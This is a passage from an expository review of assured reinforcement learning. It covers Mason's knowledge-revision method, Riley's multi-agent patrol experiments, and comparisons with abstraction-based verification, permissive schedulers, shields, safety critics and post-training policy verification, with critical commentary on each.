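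The program compares the moves in the old and new plans to decide which Q-values still apply. If both plans send an agent with flag D from HallA to HallB, the program copies the Q-values for every square of HallA in that situation, even if the estimated risk of the move has changed. The copied values may not be optimal, but they give the agent a better start than arbitrary ones.

The engineers also have to build a model that is easy to correct. If they believe there is no doorway between RoomA and RoomB, they include one anyway and set its probability of capture to 1, so that safe plans avoid it. If they later find a doorway there, they only have to change that probability.

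Mason ran 30 trials on each task, each with a different set of errors in the model. He changed up to four probabilities by random amounts from a normal distribution, together with up to two flag values or the cost of prompts at different stages. For the flag mission, he also added doorways between all adjacent areas. He does not give the spread of the random changes, so it is hard to tell how wrong the models were.

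ARL-KR found a safe policy in 26 of the 30 flag trials. Sixteen needed one revision, seven needed two and three needed three. In the other four, an extensive search found no safe plan, and there may not have been one. All 30 hand-washing trials succeeded after a single revision. One revision was enough because a hand-washing plan still lets the user pass through every stage, so one training run exposes all the errors. A flag plan closes some rooms, and the agent can't discover a mistake about a closed room until a later plan sends it there.

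This also means that the process corrects optimistic errors in the model better than pessimistic ones. If the model wrongly treats a harmless doorway as certain to lead to capture, every safe plan avoids it and the agent never learns that it is harmless. And if the first policy meets the requirements, the process stops, even if a correct model would have allowed a much better one. The program detects optimistic errors only after an agent has trained under a faulty plan and failed its tests. This wastes a few minutes in a simulator, but a robot would by then have been exposed to the real danger.

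Reusing Q-values saved a modest amount of time. In the flag mission, the average training run fell from 204 to 180 seconds, although filling the table took another 6.9 seconds. In the hand-washing task, it fell from 156 to 141 seconds, and filling the table took less than half a second. The benefit was largest early on, when agents with reused values earned about 50% more in the flag mission than agents starting afresh.

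However, the comparison changed more than the starting values. Mason got the best results from reuse when he also lowered the learning rate and the share of random actions, from 0.6 to 0.5 in the flag mission and from 0.5 to 0.3 in the other task. Fewer random actions shorten episodes, so some of the time saved may not come from reuse. Mason and colleagues had planned to compare knowledge revision with an engineer who inspects and rebuilds the model by hand, but the thesis reports only the comparison with fresh training.

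ARL-KR can learn that a known doorway has an unexpected camera, but it cannot add a state that the engineers left out. If the building has an extra room, someone has to restructure the model. Reusing Q-values also requires a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network stores its estimates in shared weights, so the program could not copy the estimates for HallA separately.

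A task can also change after training, so Mason proposes checking the current plan against an updated model each time the system has to act. If the plan is no longer safe, the system switches to a simple fallback, such as calling the caregiver, while the agent learns a new policy in the background. He has not tested this design and notes that it still needs a way to construct the fallback and to switch between behaviours during operation.

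## Extension to several agents, and comparison with other verification methods

*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (2021), by Joshua Riley, Calinescu and colleagues in the York group, extended ARL from one agent to teams. Riley developed the method further in a doctoral thesis supervised by Calinescu and Colin Paterson and sponsored by Dstl.

### Two robots in a nuclear plant

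The first test task was a patrol of six rooms in a simulated nuclear power plant. Two robots had to visit every room at least three times without running out of battery. Room 4 is radioactive, and each visit carries a risk of damage of 0.03 if the robot enters and leaves by Hallway A, 0.07 if it uses Hallway D both ways, and 0.04 if it uses both hallways.

The abstract model records which room each robot is in and how often the team has visited each room, counting up to three visits. This gives at most 6² × 4⁶ = 147,456 combinations. Each move between two rooms uses a fixed amount of battery, based on the longest distance between them. The team had to finish with probability at least 0.8, keep its battery at or above 0.35 and its total risk at or below 0.20.

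Chance plays a smaller part here than in the flag mission. In the published extract of the PRISM code, every move is certain to succeed. If the same is true of the rest of the model, a fixed plan finishes with probability 1 or 0, and the 0.8 figure has no effect. Radiation damage appears only as a running total of the risk from each visit. Adding the risks slightly overstates the danger, which is an error on the safe side. For example, three visits at 0.03 each add up to 0.09, while the chance of damage on at least one of them is 0.087.

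The limit of 0.20 is loose. Three visits exceed it only if the robots go in and out by Hallway D every time, so it mainly rules out extra visits. The limit also applies to the team's total, so the formula would allow one robot to make all three visits, even though Riley and colleagues introduce Room 4 as a hazard that the robots must divide sensibly between them.

Mason drew plans at random, whereas Riley and colleagues use PRISM to find a plan that minimises battery use and risk, so the result no longer depends on which plans happen to be drawn. Each line of the plan assigns a move to a robot. For example, "3_1_1" sends robot 1 from room 3 to room 1. The plan then limits the moves each robot can make. In the plan they tested, each robot had two rooms to itself and shared the other two.

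Both robots learned by Q-learning for 200 episodes, with half of their choices random. Without the plan, they needed more than 150 episodes before they finished the patrol reliably. Their final policy achieved the lowest possible risk, 0.09, but broke the battery requirement. With the plan, they needed fewer episodes to learn to finish the patrol, had enough battery left from early in training and stayed within the risk limit throughout.

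The risk limit could hold from the first episode because the robots only choose which point to visit next. Their actions are about as coarse as the moves in the plan, so they have nothing like the hidden edge of a doorway to discover. Learning also has less to contribute, since PRISM has already determined which robot should go where.

### Larger teams and other learning algorithms

Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, ran further tests, with five training runs for each.

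| Task | Team | Risk limit | Risk under the verified plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol of 8 points | 2 identical robots | 10% | About 7% throughout |
| Patrol of 6 points | 2 identical robots | 20% | 10–15% at the end of training |
| Patrol of 11 points | 2 light robots, 1 heavy shielded robot | 20% | Mostly 8–15%, settling at about 11% |
| Collecting flags in 9 rooms with cameras | 3 agents using neural networks | 30% | Erratic, but never above 30% |

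On the eight-point patrol, robots without a plan repeatedly broke the 10% limit, even late in training. On the eleven-point patrol, the plan from PRISM assigned the shielded robot mostly to irradiated points and the light robots to the long journeys. In the camera task, the plan was for the agents to collect seven flags, one more than the mission required, and they learned to collect all seven.

Three learning algorithms ran under a verified plan in the six-point patrol. Independent Q-learning, in which each robot ignores the others' choices, left the robots with 64% of their battery on average. Team-Q, which evaluates the robots' actions jointly, left them with 51% but had the lowest risk. WoLF-PHC, which adjusts the probability of each action directly, left them with the most battery, 68%.

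The robots also ran out of battery during training with all three learning methods, for the last time at episode 60 with Team-Q, 100 with WoLF-PHC and 130 with the independent learners. Riley writes that safety requirements hold during and after learning, but the 2021 paper classes an exhausted battery as a safety failure because people would have to recover the robot. The plan controlled radiation exposure from the start, but the robots still had to learn to save power.

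The abstract models grow quickly. The eight-point patrol has 8² × 4⁸ (about 4.2 million) combinations of positions and visit counts, and each extra robot multiplies that by eight. Riley used no more than three robots and expects larger teams to be demanding. He also reports that the available tools work poorly with more than two objectives at once, so engineers would have to check any others separately on the finished plan.

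The thesis extends knowledge revision to teams as well, and adds a version that corrects the abstract model while the robots are still learning. This new version can add rooms that the engineers left out, which Mason's version cannot, but only if the robots can sense risks and goals themselves.

### Verifying against the worst case

El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, at Imperial College London, published their own extension of ARL in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (2021), and describe ARL as a special case of their method. They object that engineers build ARL's abstract model by hand, that ARL comes with no proof that properties of this model carry over to the detailed task, and that it does not certify safety during learning. Riley, at York, viewed ARL more favourably in *Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning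 Using Quantitative Verification* (2021), presenting it as one of very few comprehensive solutions in the field.

The objection about training is sound, as the camera figures for the single-agent mission show. El Mqirmi and colleagues respond by building two versions of the abstract model. They check the safety limits against a version that uses the direct-view probability for every camera, and the performance targets against one that uses the hidden-view probabilities. The direct-view check accounts for careless crossings during training, but not for extra crossings.

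El Mqirmi and colleagues use three agents and looser limits than the original flag mission, for which no deterministic plan would pass the direct-view check. The probability of being caught must be below 0.15 for agent 1 and below 0.3 for agents 2 and 3. All three must reach the goal with probability at least 0.8, and the expected team reward must be at least 7. Only one of 1,000 randomly generated joint plans met every requirement.

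| Agent | Caught, worst case | Caught after training | Reaches goal, best case | Reaches goal after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.118 | 0.884 | 0.873 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.052 | 0.942 | 0.874 |

The trained team met all the requirements, with an expected reward of 7.70 against a verified 7.80. Agent 3's chance of reaching the goal was seven percentage points below the verified value, though El Mqirmi and colleagues call the match close. In about 7% of missions, time ran out before this agent was caught or reached the goal, so capture doesn't explain the gap. The timeouts suggest that the agent had not fully learned its route.

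The agents use neural networks, so the program can't delete entries from a table. Instead, it blocks a forbidden action, leaves the agent where it is and subtracts 1 from its reward. After training, El Mqirmi and colleagues switch the blocking off because the agents should have learned to avoid forbidden actions. From then on, nothing enforces the plan, and the evidence for safety is the 10,000 test runs of each final policy.

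### Automating the model and the formulas

Mason wrote his abstract models by hand. Riley's thesis includes a program that generates the PRISM code from a table with a row for each current location and a column for each possible next one. Each cell holds three numbers: whether the move is possible, its reward and its cost. A second program turns PRISM's output into a readable list of moves.

This saves a lot of typing, but the engineers still have to decide what the locations are and how dangerous each move is. The program only generates moves that always succeed, so it could not generate Mason's flag model, in which a move may end in capture. Riley advises users to learn the PRISM language in case they need to revise the code. Users also have to write the PCTL requirements themselves, though he suggests future versions could translate them from structured English.

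El Mqirmi and colleagues automate the abstraction. Their algorithm first groups detailed states that have the same labels, such as the same room and flags. It then splits any group in which one state allows a move that another cannot match, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. They prove that the resulting model satisfies the same PCTL formulas as the detailed one, as long as they do not refer to the next step or to a limited number of steps.

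However, the algorithm takes the detailed model as its input, including transition probabilities that engineers usually lack. El Mqirmi and colleagues say that the floor plan and the highest and lowest camera figures are enough for the flag mission. But the proof requires the probabilities in the detailed and abstract models to match, and each abstract model keeps only one figure per camera. The claim of safety during training therefore seems to need a further argument that the worst figures bound all the others.

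### Permissive schedulers

If the engineers do have the detailed model, they can verify it directly. Junges and colleagues did this in 2016 with permissive schedulers. A scheduler is a policy, and a permissive one may allow several actions in the same state, provided the requirements hold whichever action the agent takes. The agent then learns the rewards by exploring the permitted actions. The method suits tasks in which the engineers know the dangers but not the rewards.

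Mason objects that engineers rarely have the full transition function. The objection is strong for the hand-washing task, where the engineers would have to know how the user responds to every style of voice. It is weaker for the flag mission, where the detailed model would need all twelve camera figures instead of the four lowest, and the squares to which each applies. The owner of the cameras might well be able to supply this information.

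Mason also objects that detailed models are usually too large to check. The flag mission has only 14,976 detailed states, and the York group later ran PRISM on a patrol model with up to 4.2 million combinations, so size alone would not have ruled out a comparison on his main example. The objection is stronger for the three-agent version, which has about 820 million states.

With the extra knowledge, a permissive scheduler could keep the agent within its safety limit while exploring in the flag mission, which ARL does not do. It could forbid the steps through the middle of a doorway and leave the hidden edge open. Neither York thesis tests the two methods side by side.

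### Shields

A shield checks each action as the agent chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and has to stay in place after training. To build it, a designer treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment and works out which actions in each state can never lead to a violation of the safety rule. The designer needs a model of everything that affects safety, but not of the rewards.

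This works well when a rule must never be broken. In the flag mission, a shield that ruled out any chance of capture would close all four guarded doorways, so the agent could not earn the required reward. Later probabilistic shields allow a limited risk and express it in PCTL. One of them also uses an abstract model, but El Mqirmi and colleagues point out that this model has no rewards, so engineers cannot use it to compare plans by reward.

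ARL's filter resembles a shield that enforces a plan. An ordinary shield allows every safe action, but ARL's filter blocks safe actions that aren't in the plan. If plan A sends the agent to RoomB, the agent can't enter RoomC instead, even though the risk is the same. This restriction lets PRISM calculate the risk and reward of the whole mission in advance, because the plan fixes which doorways the agent will use. An agent with more freedom might take several small risks that are each acceptable but too high in total.

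Riley's main criticisms of shields are that they can take a long time to build, use a lot of memory for large tasks and have to keep running after training. He also likens their construction to statistical simulation and warns that it may never find a safe policy. That warning doesn't fit his description of shields as correct by construction, or his summary table, which lists a guarantee for correctly built shields.

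*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), which Calinescu co-wrote, takes a different approach, using safety critics. These are models that learn from experience to estimate how likely an action is to lead to harm. Critics can be so cautious that they rule out useful behaviour, and the paper uses uncertainty to reduce this caution. A critic doesn't need a hand-built model of the task, but its estimates are learned, so they lack the guarantee that comes from checking every state of such a model.

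### Verifying the trained policy

The remaining approach checks the policy after training, without changing the training itself. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify neural networks that choose their actions at random with learned probabilities. Their program groups similar situations into regions and calculates the lowest and highest probability that the network might give each action in a region. If the range is too wide, it splits the region. An extended version of PRISM then computes the worst case, which gives an upper limit on the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps.

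They tested three small control tasks with a time limit of three hours. In one, a car has to avoid hitting the vehicle in front. The best result was a failure probability of at most 0.031 over seven steps, which took 152 minutes. A coarser analysis took 52 minutes and gave an upper bound of 0.12. In another task, a pole has to stay upright, and they could verify only six steps.

The upper limits on the probability of failure can be far too pessimistic. For a controller that keeps a ball bouncing, one way of drawing the regions gave a limit of 0.63 over 20 steps, while another proved that the same controller never fails in that time. A high limit may therefore result from a crude analysis rather than a dangerous policy, but a low one can be trusted if the model of the environment is right. The model must specify the effect of every action, and the method offers no protection during training.

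Bacci and Parker check what the agent has actually learned, which is where ARL's guarantee is weakest. The York policies for the flag mission would have been much easier to check than a neural network, because they are tables that fix one action for each state and the detailed model is small. Mason's simulator already contained all the camera probabilities, so he could have used PRISM to compute the exact chance of reaching the goal instead of estimating it from 10,000 runs.
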